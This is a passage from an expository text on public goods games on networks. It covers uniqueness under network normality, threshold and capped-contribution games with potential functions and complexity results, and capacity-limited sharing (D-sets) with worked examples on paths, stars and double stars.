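If the neighbours give one more unit, i wants γᵢ′ (the slope of γᵢ) more units of the good in total, and so gives 1 − γᵢ′ fewer. The quantity 1 − γᵢ′ plays the role of δ. It is ½ for someone who always spends half of their combined income on the public good. In general it can differ between people and change with income, in which case best responses are no longer straight lines and the quadratic potential no longer applies.

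Existence again follows from Brouwer's theorem, since best responses are continuous and nobody can give more than their income. For uniqueness, Allouch assumes what he calls network normality:

1 − 1/|λmin| < γᵢ′ < 1

for every person at every level of income. This means that the response 1 − γᵢ′ is always positive but less than 1/|λmin|. When everyone is linked to everyone else, |λmin| = 1, and the condition only requires people to spend part of any extra income on each of the two goods. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian had already proved uniqueness in that case.

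To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose there are two equilibria. Let dᵢ be the difference between i's contributions in them, and Dᵢ the difference between the neighbours' totals. Each person gives less when the neighbours give more, so dᵢ and Dᵢ have opposite signs unless one of them is zero. There is also a number a < 1/|λmin| such that |dᵢ| ≤ a|Dᵢ| for everyone. Multiplying both sides by |dᵢ| gives dᵢ² ≤ −a dᵢDᵢ. Adding this up over all players, and using the fact that D = Gd, we get

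dᵀ(I + aG)d ≤ 0.

But a|λmin| < 1, so the left-hand side is positive unless every dᵢ is zero, and the two equilibria must be the same. Allouch also shows that this equilibrium is stable under gradual adjustment. *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (2025) gives another uniqueness condition based on the lowest eigenvalue, for players who differ from each other and may have convex costs.

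Network normality can be a strong assumption, and Allouch describes this as the main limitation of his result. On a star with 100 leaves, the lowest eigenvalue is −10, so the assumption requires everyone to spend more than 90% of any extra income on the public good. The requirement stays moderate on some large networks. If each player belongs to two clubs and is linked to everyone who shares a club with them, |λmin| is at most 2, so spending more than half is enough.

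Income also affects who contributes. In Allouch's example, four people on a star with three leaves each spend half of their combined income on the public good. If each leaf has an income of 1, the best responses give three cases:

| Centre's income | Contributors |
|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | the three leaves |
| between 1.5 and 2 | everyone |
| 2 or more | the centre |

The equilibrium is unique in each case, because |λmin| = √3 and the response of ½ is less than 1/√3.

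Redistributing income can change the total amount of the good even if the same people keep contributing. Suppose the centre has an income of 1.7 and gives 0.4, while each of the three leaves gives 0.3. If each leaf transfers 0.01 of its income to the centre, the centre's contribution rises to 0.49 but each leaf's falls to 0.25, so the total drops from 1.3 to 1.24. When everyone is linked to everyone else, a small transfer between contributors leaves the total unchanged, because each person changes their contribution by exactly the amount they gain or lose. Allouch shows that, under network normality, every small transfer among contributors is guaranteed to leave the total unchanged if and only if the contributors are all linked to each other. For everyone's consumption of both goods to stay the same, the contributors must also have the same neighbours outside their group.

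## When one contributor is not enough: thresholds and caps

Suppose several towns can each buy one fire engine, which can also help in the towns next door. In the best-shot game, a town buys an engine only if none of its neighbours has one. But a large fire may take two engines to put out. If a second engine within reach is worth its price and a third is not, a town buys an engine when at most one of its neighbours has one, and otherwise relies on its neighbours.

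More generally, let player v contribute exactly when fewer than kᵥ neighbours do. The threshold kᵥ is a positive whole number that can differ between players. If every threshold is 1, this is the best-shot game. A player v with fewer than kᵥ neighbours always contributes.

### Best-response patterns

Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, write such rules as best-response patterns, which are lists of zeros and ones that give a player's best response to 0, 1, 2, ... contributing neighbours. The pattern is 1,0,0,0,... for a threshold of 1 and 1,1,0,0,... for a threshold of 2. These patterns are decreasing, because the ones all come before the zeros. With other patterns, such as 1,0,1,0,0,..., a network may have no pure equilibrium.

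In *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, Klimm and Stahlberg (2023) point out that decreasing patterns arise from diminishing returns. Let b(j) be a player's benefit from j units within reach, and let c be the cost of contributing one unit. If j neighbours contribute, the player gains b(j + 1) − b(j) by contributing too. When b is concave, this gain shrinks as j grows, so the player contributes only if the number of contributing neighbours is below some threshold. In the logarithmic example b(x) = 2 ln(1 + x), the first unit adds about 1.39, the second 0.81 and the third 0.58. If c = ⅔, the first two units add more than c and the third adds less, so the threshold is 2.

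Gilboa and Nisan assume that the gain from contributing never exactly equals the cost, so that players always have a single best response. With diminishing returns, a pure equilibrium would exist even with ties, because we could suppose that indifferent players contribute, and any equilibrium of that game would also be an equilibrium of the original.

For the pattern 1,1,0,0,..., Gilboa and Nisan proved that every network has a pure equilibrium and gave a fast procedure for finding one:

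1. Find a maximal independent set S, and let only its members contribute.
2. Go through the other players one at a time. Let each one contribute if exactly one of their neighbours is contributing at that moment.
3. If nobody wants to change, stop. Otherwise some member u of S has two or more contributing neighbours. Remove u from S, add each of u's neighbours who has no neighbour in S at that point, and start again from the new S.

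The procedure ends because S grows every time. The neighbours who give u a reason to stop had no contributing neighbour except u when they joined. They are therefore not linked to each other or to the rest of S, so S loses one member and gains at least two. Suppose S starts as only the centre of a star with four leaves. Each leaf then joins, which leaves the centre with four contributing neighbours. The procedure replaces the centre with the leaves and stops.

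Gilboa and Nisan suspected, but did not prove, that the pattern 1,1,1,0,0,... also guarantees an equilibrium. Klimm and Stahlberg proved this for all decreasing patterns, even when players have different thresholds.

### A potential function for any thresholds

The proof uses a function that falls with every improving move:

Φ = (number of links between contributors) + (sum of kᵥ − ½ over all players v who do not contribute).

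Suppose v has j contributing neighbours.

- If v starts contributing, then j ≤ kᵥ − 1. The number of links between contributors rises by j, and the sum loses kᵥ − ½. Φ changes by j − kᵥ + ½, which is at most −½.
- If v stops contributing, then j ≥ kᵥ. The number of links falls by j, and the sum gains kᵥ − ½. Φ changes by kᵥ − ½ − j, which is again at most −½.

Φ is therefore a potential function, so every network has a pure equilibrium, whatever the thresholds.

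When all thresholds are 1, Φ is the number of links between contributors plus half the number of free riders. Up to a constant, this is −½ times the potential used earlier for the best-shot game. The quadratic potential in Bramoullé and Kranton's survey equals a constant minus Φ if each player's target is kᵥ, a neighbour's unit counts in full and everyone must give 0 or 1.

Klimm and Stahlberg found their potential by rewriting the game as a congestion game, in which players choose between resources, such as roads, whose cost depends on how many people use them. A contributor uses all of their own links, and each link costs them 1 if the neighbour at the other end uses it too. A free rider pays a fixed cost of kᵥ − ½ instead. Contributing is then cheaper exactly when fewer than kᵥ neighbours contribute. (Their printed formula takes the second sum over contributors, apparently by mistake,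 since their own construction gives the sum over free riders.)

On the path a-b-c-d with every threshold equal to 2, players who start with no contributors and take turns in alphabetical order make five moves:

| Move | Contributors afterwards | Links between them | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | nobody | 0 | 6 |
| a starts | a | 0 | 4.5 |
| b starts | a, b | 1 | 4 |
| c starts | a, b, c | 2 | 3.5 |
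| d starts | a, b, c, d | 3 | 3 |
| b stops | a, c, d | 1 | 2.5 |

### How many moves it takes

The potential also limits how many moves players can make before reaching an equilibrium. Let dᵥ be v's number of neighbours and m the number of links in the network. Any threshold above dᵥ + 1 has the same effect as dᵥ + 1, so we can assume kᵥ ≤ dᵥ + 1. If we credit half of each link between contributors to each of the two players, a contributor adds at most dᵥ/2 to Φ and a free rider at most dᵥ + ½. The numbers of neighbours add up to 2m, so Φ is at most 2m + n/2. Since Φ is never negative and each move lowers it by at least ½, there are at most 4m + n moves. A network of n players has at most n(n − 1)/2 links, so this limit is below 2n². Klimm and Stahlberg likewise found that the number of moves is at most of order n².

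Gairing, Hedetniemi and Jacobs (2004) had already studied this process with a common threshold k, as a method for computer networks, in *Self-Stabilizing Maximal k-Dependent Sets in Linear Time*. Each machine looks only at its neighbours' states and switches itself on or off by the same rule, and the network has to settle from any starting point, including one produced by a fault. They proved that it settles within (2k − 1)n + 2m moves, and conjectured that the true maximum grows only in proportion to n.

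In the best-shot game, no player moves more than twice, because a player who starts contributing never has a reason to stop. When k = 2, a player may have a reason to stop. Ann can start when one neighbour contributes, and another neighbour may then start as well, leaving Ann with more contributors than she needs. In the table above, b starts and later stops for this reason.

Gairing and colleagues show that when k = 2, there is no fixed limit on how many times a player can move. Take a tree of seven players, with a root linked to two middle players, each linked to two leaves. Nobody contributes at first.

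- The root starts, then the middle players, then the leaves. Each has at most one contributing neighbour when they start.
- The root now has two contributing neighbours and stops. Each middle player still has two contributing leaves and stops too.
- The root has no contributing neighbour any more, so it starts again.

The process ends there, with the root and the leaves contributing, after the root has moved three times. Each further level of the tree allows the root one more move. With four levels, the root can move four times, and the 15 players make 26 moves in total.

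### Links of different strengths

A neighbouring town's engine may be more useful if the road between the towns is good. To allow for this, let each link have a positive whole-number weight that is the same in both directions. Player v now contributes when the total weight of its links to contributing neighbours is less than kᵥ. If the first part of Φ adds up the weights of the links between contributors instead of counting those links, the same proof works, so a pure equilibrium still exists.

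Reaching an equilibrium may take far longer. The earlier argument now gives a limit of 4W + n moves, where W is the total weight of all links. This limit is manageable if the weights are small. But a 30-digit weight takes little space to write down, and it raises the limit to more moves than any computer could carry out.

Klimm and Stahlberg proved that finding an equilibrium of the weighted game is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems in which each candidate solution has a value and a set of neighbouring solutions, and the task is to find one that no neighbouring solution improves on. There must be fast algorithms for producing an initial solution, calculating a solution's value, and finding a better neighbouring solution or establishing that there is none. In the weighted game, a candidate solution is a list of all players' choices, its value is Φ, and its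 neighbouring solutions are the lists that differ from it in one player's choice.

A solution always exists, but a search that improves one step at a time may need an enormous number of steps to reach it. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Such a method would not have to follow the improving moves, so a long search does not by itself prove that the problem is hard. NP-completeness does not help describe this difficulty, because an equilibrium always exists.

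A special case shows why finding an equilibrium is hard. Let each player's threshold be half the total weight of their links, rounded up. Players then contribute if less than half of that weight leads to contributors, and free ride otherwise. In equilibrium, no player can increase the total weight of the links between contributors and free riders by switching groups. Finding a division with this property is known to be PLS-complete, so finding an equilibrium is at least as hard. Klimm and Stahlberg's proof instead starts from threshold games, a type of congestion game in which each player chooses between a fixed cost and a cost that depends on what others do.

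### Insulated sets

If links again have equal strength and everyone has the same threshold k, then in equilibrium each contributor has at most k − 1 contributing neighbours, and each free rider has at least k. Graph theorists call this set of contributors a (k − 1)-insulated set. A set is r-insulated if each member has at most r neighbours in the set and each outsider has at least r + 1. A 0-insulated set is a maximal independent set.

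On the path with k = 2, players a and d have only one neighbour each, so they always contribute. Player b then contributes exactly when c does not, so the equilibria are {a,b,d} and {a,c,d}. The small graphs have the following equilibria:

| Threshold | Path | Star with four leaves | Double star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a,c}; {a,d}; {b,d} | centre; four leaves | six leaves; one hub and the other hub's leaves |
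| 2 | {a,b,d}; {a,c,d} | four leaves | six leaves |
| 3 | everyone | four leaves | six leaves |
| 4 | everyone | four leaves | six leaves and either hub |
| 5 or more | everyone | everyone | everyone |

Free riders always have at least k units within reach, but contributors may have fewer. In the equilibrium {a,b,d} on the path, d has only its own unit and would like a second, but c does not contribute because it already has two contributing neighbours.

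The greedy procedure for maximal independent sets does not carry over directly. With k = 2, the natural version adds players to a set as long as no member has more than one neighbour in it. On the path, this can stop at {b,c}, because adding a would give b two neighbours in the set and adding d would give c two. But {b,c} is not an equilibrium, because a has only one contributing neighbour and so wants to contribute, and once a contributes, b wants to stop.

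Mathematicians knew that insulated sets always exist well before the question came up for these games. As Bouchou and Blidia (2014) recount in *On the k-independence number in graphs*, Odile Favaron proved in 1985 that a suitable set can be found by maximising

k × (number of members) − (number of links between members)

over all sets whose members each have at most k − 1 neighbours inside. Every outsider then has at least k neighbours in the set, so its members can be the contributors in an equilibrium. For k = 3, this is the existence result that Gilboa and Nisan suspected in 2022. Gairing and colleagues had also presented the existence of these sets as new. Arun Jagota, Giri Narasimhan and Ľubomír Šoltés, who studied insulated sets in a 2001 paper, also established that every graph has an r-insulated set for each r.

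Favaron's function is −Φ with each member counting for k instead of k − ½. The difference matters when a contributor has exactly k contributing neighbours. Such a player wants to stop, but stopping leaves Favaron's function unchanged, so the theorem has to restrict the sets it considers. If each member counts for any value strictly between k − 1 and k, every improving move raises the function and no restriction is needed.

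*On f-domination number of a graph* (Zhou, 1996) extended Favaron's theorem to vertices with different thresholds, replacing k times the number of members with Σ kᵥ over the members. In games, this already covers every mixture of decreasing patterns. Suppose a and d on the path have a threshold of 1, while b and c have a threshold of 2. The equilibria are then {a,c}, {b,d} and {b,c}. In {b,c}, both b and c contribute because each has only one contributing neighbour, while a and d each have the one they need. The set {a,d} is no longer an equilibrium, because b and c would each have one contributing neighbour but need two.

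Besides establishing that an equilibrium exists, Klimm and Stahlberg add a link to players' own behaviour by showing that any sequence of improving moves leads to one quickly.

A higher threshold usually calls for more contributors, but an equilibrium with threshold k can have at most k times as many contributors as the largest equilibrium of the best-shot game on the same network. Each contributor has at most k − 1 contributing neighbours, so we can place the contributors one at a time into k groups, each time choosing a group that contains none of that contributor's neighbours. The largest group is an independent set with at least a kth of all the contributors. A network of separate pairs of friends reaches the limit for k = 2, because both friends in each pair contribute instead of one. For a tree with three or more players, Bouchou and Blidia's results imply that the number of contributors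 for k = 2 is at least one below the limit. The path with four players attains this bound, with three contributors and a limit of four.

### Amounts with a cap

In the Bramoullé-Kranton model, any player can provide the whole target amount alone. Allouch and King drop this assumption, since people may have too little money, time or skill. Each player chooses an amount between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same target k ≥ 1, which need not be a whole number. If player i's neighbours give sᵢ in total, the best response is

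max(0, min(1, k − sᵢ)).

The player tops up the neighbours' total to k if one unit or less is enough, and otherwise gives the full unit. Three kinds of choice are possible in equilibrium:

- A free rider gives 0 and receives at least k.
- A full contributor gives 1 and receives at most k − 1.
- A partial contributor gives k − sᵢ and receives between k − 1 and k.

A pure equilibrium exists for every k, again by Brouwer's theorem. Bramoullé and Kranton note that maximising the quadratic potential over all permitted amounts gives another proof.

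Whether an equilibrium exists without partial contributors depends on k. When k is a whole number, a full contributor can have at most k − 1 contributing neighbours and a free rider must have at least k. These conditions define a (k − 1)-insulated set. Since every network has such a set, Allouch and King conclude that an all-or-nothing equilibrium always exists. Its contributors are the same as in the yes-or-no game with threshold k.

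Now suppose k is not a whole number, and let m be k rounded down. A player with exactly m contributing neighbours wants to give k − m, which is more than 0 but less than 1. So in an all-or-nothing equilibrium, no one has exactly m contributing neighbours. Contributors must have at most m − 1, and free riders at least m + 1. Some networks have no set of players that meets both conditions.

The triangle with k = 1.5 is an example. Here nobody may have exactly one contributing neighbour.

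- If nobody contributes, each player wants to give 1.
- If one player gives 1, the other two each want to give 0.5.
- If two players give 1, each of them wants to cut back to 0.5.
- If all three give 1, each of them wants to give nothing.

But the amounts (1, 0.5, 0) are an equilibrium. The first player receives 0.5 from the others and so gives the full unit, the second receives 1 and adds 0.5, and the third receives 1.5 and gives nothing. More generally, when everyone is linked to everyone else and k is below the number of players, the equilibria are all the ways of splitting a total of k so that nobody gives more than 1. If k is not a whole number, at least one player must give a fractional amount.

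The option of giving a fraction rules out the all-or-nothing outcomes. If the players on the triangle could only choose 0 or 1, someone with one contributing neighbour would have to round the desired 0.5 up or down. The threshold would be 1 or 2, depending on the exact benefit and cost, and one or two players would contribute in equilibrium.

On the path, all-or-nothing equilibria disappear and return as the target rises:

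| Target k | Equilibrium amounts for a, b, c, d | All-or-nothing equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (1, t, 0.5 − t, 1) for t from 0 to 0.5; (1.5 − t, t, 0, 1) for t from 0.5 to 1, and its mirror image | none |
| 2 | (1, t, 1 − t, 1) for t from 0 to 1 | {a,b,d}; {a,c,d} |
| 2.5 | (1, t, 1.5 − t, 1) for t from 0.5 to 1 | none |
| 3 or more | (1, 1, 1, 1) | everyone |

For any target k from 1 to 3, contributions on the path total k + 1 in every equilibrium. When k is a whole number, some equilibria have every contributor giving a full unit. Otherwise, someone has to give a fraction of a unit.

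A fractional target does not always cause this problem. On the star with four leaves, every target k above 1 and up to 4 has exactly one equilibrium, in which each leaf gives 1 and the centre gives nothing. The centre alone cannot satisfy the leaves if the target is even slightly above 1. If k is between 4 and 5, the leaves' four units are not enough for the centre, so it adds k − 4. At 5 and above, everyone gives 1.

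Allouch and King show that any all-or-nothing equilibrium for a fractional target passes the stability test from Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 paper. Full contributors receive strictly less than k − 1, so they still want to give the full unit if they receive a little more. Free riders receive strictly more than k, so they still want to give nothing if they receive a little less. Everyone therefore returns to their original choice after one round.

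With a whole target, this margin can be missing. On the path with k = 2, player c receives exactly 2 in the equilibrium {a,b,d}. Effort can then shift from b to c through a chain of equilibria, and neither player has a reason to return. An equilibrium in which everyone gives 1 is always stable on a connected network, even with a whole target. Contributions cannot rise above 1, so a disturbance can only reduce what players receive, and everyone still wants to give 1.

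Allouch and King observe that stars and networks where everyone is linked to everyone else always have an equilibrium with at most one partial contributor. They left open whether something similar holds for other networks, but the limit of one does not hold in general. Two triangles joined by a single link, with k = 1.5, are a counterexample. Each triangle has two players with no links outside it, so for both of them, their own contribution and their neighbours' add up to the triangle's total. If this total were below 1.5, both would give 1, and the total would be at least 2. If it were above 1.5, both would give nothing, and the total would be at most the 1 unit the third player can give. So the total in each triangle is exactly 1.5 in every equilibrium, and each triangle contains at least one partial contributor. If more triangles are joined in a row this way, every equilibrium has at least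 as many partial contributors as triangles.

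## When a contributor can share with only some neighbours

A streaming account may allow only a few people to watch at once, and a car has a limited number of seats. *Netflix Games* (Gerke, Gutin and colleagues, 2019), published in a journal in 2024 as *Public goods in networks with constraints on sharing*, studies goods of this kind. As in the best-shot game, each player needs access to one unit, and contributing costs c. But player i can share with at most κᵢ neighbours. A contributor with more neighbours than that names exactly κᵢ of them as co-users, and any other contributor names all their neighbours.

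Contributors get 1 − c. Free riders get 1 if at least one contributor names them and 0 otherwise. Whom a player names affects the neighbours but never the player's own payoff, so a pure equilibrium has to meet just two conditions:

- At least one contributor names each free rider. Otherwise the free rider would rather contribute.
- No contributor names another contributor. Otherwise the second one would rather stop.

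Gerke and colleagues call the contributors drivers and the free riders passengers, and a set of contributors that can arise in equilibrium is a D-set. To test whether a set is a D-set, we check that each member has enough neighbours outside the set to fill its places, and that the places can cover every outsider. If both are true, each outsider first gets a place with a neighbouring member, and members then give any leftover places to their other neighbours outside the set.

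Without the rule that contributors must fill their places, it would be an equilibrium for everyone to contribute and nobody to share. Gutin, Neary and Yeo (2020), in *Exact capacitated domination*, also defend the rule on the grounds that any set of contributors that breaks it is Pareto-inefficient, but this isn't always true. If everyone on the double star has four places, the hubs I and J can each share with their own three leaves and not with each other. This outcome is Pareto-efficient even though each hub has an empty place.

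### Building an equilibrium

Every finite network has a D-set, whatever the players' capacities. The proof is by induction on the number of players. In a network with one player, that player contributes. For a larger network, suppose that every network with fewer players has an equilibrium. There are two cases.

1. Some player u has enough places for all their neighbours. Let u contribute and name them all. Then remove u and these neighbours, and take an equilibrium of the network that remains. Some of its contributors may now have places to spare, because they lost neighbours in the removal. They give these places to the removed neighbours, who are all free riders. None of these contributors is linked to u, so none of them names u.
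2. Every player has more neighbours than places. Pick any player u and delete links until u has exactly κᵤ neighbours. Each other player loses at most one link and had at least one to spare, so everyone can still fill their places. Any equilibrium of the reduced network is therefore an equilibrium of the original one. Since u now has enough places for all their neighbours, the first case applies.

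A triangle in which each player has one place needs both steps. Call the players u, v and w. Each has two neighbours, so we delete the link between u and w. Now u has only one neighbour, v, so u contributes and names v. We then remove u and v. This leaves w alone, so w contributes and gives their spare place to v. In this equilibrium, u and w can both contribute despite their link in the original triangle because neither shares with the other.

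The first step removes at least one player each time, so the proof also gives an algorithm that finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. But on the double star with three places each, only the leaves can share with all their neighbours, so the algorithm must start by making a leaf contribute. Gerke and colleagues note that it therefore never finds the equilibrium with the fewest contributors, in which only the two hubs contribute.

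The construction also works when players choose whole-number amounts and want to reach a target e*. Each member of the D-set gives e*, and the others give nothing. The benefit function need not be concave, as long as e* is the best amount for a player who receives nothing and no player wants to add more once they have e*.

Players can also give part of the target e* in equilibrium, but such equilibria don't survive small disturbances if players keep naming the same neighbours. A player who gives part of e* must receive the rest from others who also give only part of it, and who depend on others in the same way. Following this chain back must eventually lead to a loop, and an error can travel around the loop forever, alternating between too much and too little. In an example with six players and a target of 4, Gerke and colleagues let one player give 2 instead of 3. Twelve rounds later nobody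 gives anything, and from then on all six alternate between giving 4 and 0.

### Why improving moves can go round in a circle

Gerke and colleagues need a construction because their game has no potential function. A triangle with vertices u, v and w, where each contributor can share with only one neighbour, shows why it has none. Suppose u contributes and shares with v, which leaves w without access.

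| Move | Contributors afterwards |
|---|---|
| w starts and names u | u, w |
| u stops | w |
| v starts and names w | v, w |
| w stops | v |
| u starts and names v | u, v |
| v stops | u |

Each move raises the payoff of the player who makes it, but after six moves the players are back at their starting strategies. Such a cycle rules out a potential function, as it does in matching pennies.

This can't happen in the best-shot game, because a contributor's neighbours never have a reason to start contributing. With limited places, they may have one. When w starts, w has no place left for v, so v can later start and give w a reason to stop. The cycle also depends on whom the players name. If w had named v instead of u at the first move, the players would have reached an equilibrium at once. But a player's own payoff doesn't depend on whom they name, so w has no incentive to choose v over u.

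Another model of partial sharing lets players decide about each link separately, with a cost for each link they choose. *Edge-Binary Public Goods Games* (Hamm and de Lima, 2026) shows that a pure equilibrium may not exist in this model, even on a path of three identical players. In the example, choosing a link costs 1. A player's benefit is 2 if the player and their neighbours together make one to three choices on the player's links, and 100 if they make four, which is possible only for the middle player.

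- If neither end player chooses their link, the middle player chooses one of the two, and the end player who is left out then wants to choose theirs.
- If both end players choose, the middle player chooses both links to get the 100. The end players then have access anyway and want to stop.
- If only one end player chooses, the middle player is content to do nothing, so the other end player wants to choose too.

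The jump from 2 to 100 gives the middle player a reason to do more when the neighbours do more. Gerke and colleagues' game has no such jump, and a contributor pays a single cost regardless of how many neighbours they choose to share with.

### How D-sets differ from maximal independent sets

If every player has enough capacity for all their neighbours, the game is the best-shot game and the D-sets are the maximal independent sets. If every player has zero capacity, everyone contributes. Intermediate cases can be quite different from both. In the table, all players have the same capacity.

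| Places per player | Path | Star with four leaves | Double star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a,c}; {a,d}; {b,d}; {b,c} | four leaves | six leaves |
| 2 | {a,c}; {a,d}; {b,d} | four leaves | six leaves |
| 3 | as for 2 | four leaves | six leaves; one hub and the other hub's leaves; both hubs |
| 4 or more | as for 2 | centre; four leaves | six leaves; one hub and the other hub's leaves |

When each contributor can share with only one neighbour, an equilibrium divides the network into separate stars of at least two players. The leaves of each star contribute and share with its centre, and in a star of two either player can be the contributor. The path a-b-c-d can only be divided into the pairs a-b and c-d. Choosing one contributor from each pair gives four D-sets, including {b,c}, where b shares with a and c shares with d. If each contributor could share with two neighbours, b would have to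 share with c as well, and {b,c} would no longer be an equilibrium.

Every D-set is a dominating set, since every free rider has a neighbour who names them. But a player may belong to no D-set, even though every player belongs to some maximal independent set. For example, the centre of the star can't contribute in equilibrium if it has three places. One leaf would be left out and have to contribute, and it would name the centre, its only neighbour.

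One D-set can also contain another, which is impossible for maximal independent sets. Suppose five players are all linked to each other and each can share with two others. Any two of them can contribute and serve the other three. Any three can also contribute, all naming the same two free riders. None of the three has a reason to stop, because whoever stopped would lose access. This equilibrium with three contributors is not Pareto-efficient. If only two of them contributed and served everyone else, the third would save the cost c and nobody would be worse off. In the best-shot game, by contrast, every pure equilibrium is Pareto-efficient.

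Limited sharing can also greatly increase the number of equilibria. Gutin, Neary and Yeo (2020), in *Uniqueness of DP-Nash Subgraphs and D-sets in Capacitated Graphs of Netflix Games*, consider 3n players who are all linked to each other and can each share with up to two others. Any group of between n and 3n − 2 players is a D-set. With 15 players, this gives 30,811 D-sets, compared with 15 maximal independent sets.

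### More places can mean more contributors

People on a star can need fewer cars when each car has more seats. If the star has four leaves, all four must contribute until the centre has four places to offer, and then the centre can contribute alone. This does not hold on the double star, which Gerke and colleagues describe as a party outside town. A couple, Isabella and John, are the hosts, and each invites three friends. Everyone owns a car but would rather be a passenger.

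If each car has one or two passenger seats, all six friends have to drive. With three seats, Isabella can take her three friends and John can take his, so two cars are enough. With four seats, this is no longer an equilibrium, because Isabella has room for John as well. The game is then the same as the best-shot game, where the equilibrium with the fewest contributors has four.

With k ≥ 2 friends each, the smallest D-set has 2k members when everyone has k − 1 places, two when everyone has k, and k + 1 when everyone has more. (The 2019 paper gives the first number as 2k − 2, apparently by mistake.) One extra place can therefore shrink the smallest D-set by arbitrarily many members, and the next can enlarge it by arbitrarily many.

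The largest D-set can move in either direction too:

- It can shrink. If two of Isabella's friends also know each other, all six friends can still drive when each car has one seat. With unlimited sharing, at most five people drive in equilibrium, because the two friends who know each other can't both do so.
- It can grow. Suppose seven players are all linked to each other, two of them have two places and the other five have six. Every equilibrium then has a single contributor, who is one of the five. The other two could serve only four of the remaining five players between them. If one of these two gets a third place, they can serve all five, and together they form a D-set.

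Gerke and colleagues do show that when a single player gets one more place, the smallest D-set after the change is never larger than the largest D-set before it. Their proof uses induction, removing players or links much as the existence proof does.

The 2019 paper states this result more generally, for any two lists of capacities κ and κ′ with κᵢ ≤ κ′ᵢ for every player:

size of the smallest D-set under κ′ ≤ size of the largest D-set under κ.

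Raising the capacities one place at a time isn't enough to prove the general statement, because the largest D-set may grow along the way. The statement is in fact false if some players can have no places. Suppose the centre of the star has three places and the four leaves have none. Nobody can name the centre, so it must contribute. It serves three leaves, and the fourth contributes for itself, so every equilibrium has two contributors. If each leaf instead has one place, a leaf that contributes must name the centre, and the only equilibrium is the one in which all four leaves contribute. The smallest D-set then has four members, which is more than the two in the largest D-set before the change.

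Finding the smallest or the largest D-set is NP-hard in general, since unlimited sharing is a special case.

### When there is only one equilibrium

In the best-shot game, any network with at least one link has several pure equilibria, because for any two linked players, each contributes in some equilibrium but they never both contribute in the same one. With limited places there may be only one D-set, as on the star where each player has three places. Gutin and colleagues worked out exactly when there is only one.

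We can reduce any capacity above a player's number of neighbours to that number, and delete links between players who both have no places, since neither change affects the equilibria. The players then fall into three groups:

- X contains those who have enough places for all their neighbours.
- Y contains those who don't, but who have a neighbour in X.
- Z contains everyone else.

If two players in X are linked, there are at least two D-sets, because we can start the construction with either player, who then contributes and names the other. A similar argument applies to two linked players in Z, and nobody in Z has a neighbour in X. A unique D-set therefore requires that no two players in X ∪ Z are linked. In that case X ∪ Z is a D-set, and everyone in Y free rides.

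It remains to rule out equilibria in which some players in Y contribute. Let W be a non-empty set of players in Y who each have at least one place, and suppose they contribute. Some players in X and Z may then have too few non-contributing neighbours to fill their places. Let L(W) be the set of these players. They can't contribute in equilibrium, so they need someone to name them. If W contains all the contributors in Y who have places, only its members can do this, because all the neighbours of players in X and Z are in Y. This is impossible if L(W) has more members than W has places. Gutin and colleagues proved that the D-set is unique exactly when X ∪ Z is independent and

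|L(W)| > Σ κᵢ, summed over the players i in W,

for every such set W.

On the double star with two places each, the leaves are in X and the hubs are in Y. If one hub contributed, its three leaves would need access, but it could serve only two of them. If both hubs contributed, all six leaves would need access, but the hubs would have only four places. The six leaves are therefore the only D-set. With three places each, the hubs can serve all their leaves, and other D-sets exist.

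If every player has at least one place, a unique D-set is also the unique largest independent set of the network. Any independent set that contains some players W from Y must leave out all of W's neighbours in X ∪ Z. There are more of these neighbours than members of W, so the set is smaller than X ∪ Z. The unique D-set therefore has as many contributors as the equilibrium with the most contributors in the best-shot game on the same network. This result can fail when some players have no places. If the centre of the star has four places and the leaves have none, the centre alone is the only D-set.

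Equilibria can have the same contributors but differ in who shares with whom. Suppose two players are both linked to the same three others, who cannot share with anyone. One of the two can share with all three, and the other with only one. Both must contribute, but the second can choose any of the three to share with. There is therefore one D-set but three equilibria, which differ only in whom the second player shares with.

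Deciding whether both the contributors and their choices of co-users are unique is easier than deciding whether the contributors alone are. If every player has at least one place, unique choices require Z to be empty, because a player in Z has more neighbours than places and could name different ones. The condition on W then becomes a matching problem. The choices are unique if, whichever player we remove from X, we can still fill every place of the players in Y with players in X linked to them, using each player in X at most once. A computer can check this in polynomial time.

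When Z is not empty, the number of sets for which the condition on W must hold can grow exponentially with the number of players. Gutin and colleagues showed that deciding whether the D-set is unique is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every yes-or-no question whose "no" answers a computer can check quickly. Here, two different D-sets prove that the answer is "no".

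Deciding whether a network has a unique D-set becomes hard when every player has two places. If everyone has one place, X is the set of players with only one link, and a connected network with at least two players has a unique D-set exactly when X ∪ Z is independent and each player in Y has at least two neighbours in X. For two places, Gutin and colleagues turn any satisfiability problem with three terms per clause into a network that always has one known D-set and has a second exactly when the problem has a solution. A similar construction works whenever all players have the same larger number of places. Checking every possible set of contributors always gives the answer, but with 30 players there are already about a billion sets.

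## When the wish to contribute rises and falls: undirected networks without a pure equilibrium

A pure equilibrium always exists when returns diminish, but they don't always diminish. Suppose one fire engine can put out a house fire, a second adds little, and three can fight a factory fire. An engine costs 1, and the first four engines within a town's reach are worth an extra 2, 0.5, 2 and 0.5 to it. The town then buys an engine if none or exactly two of its neighbours have one, but not if one or three do.

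The total benefit of one to four engines is 2, 2.5, 4.5 and 5, so it always rises, but it isn't concave because the third engine adds more than the second. If every further engine adds 0.5, the best-response pattern is 1,0,1,0,0,0,..., which we call the 0-or-2 pattern. If the fourth engine adds 2 instead of the third, we get the 0-or-3 pattern, 1,0,0,1,0,0,..., in which players contribute when exactly zero or three of their neighbours do.

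The three small graphs still have pure equilibria under both patterns:

| Players contribute beside | Path | Star with four leaves | Double star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 contributors | {a,c}; {a,d}; {b,d} | centre; four leaves | six leaves; one hub and the other hub's leaves |
| 0 or 2 | {a,d} | centre; four leaves | six leaves; one hub and the other hub's leaves |
| 0 or 3 | {a,c}; {a,d}; {b,d} | centre; four leaves | one hub and the other hub's leaves |
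| any even number | {a,d} | centre | six leaves |

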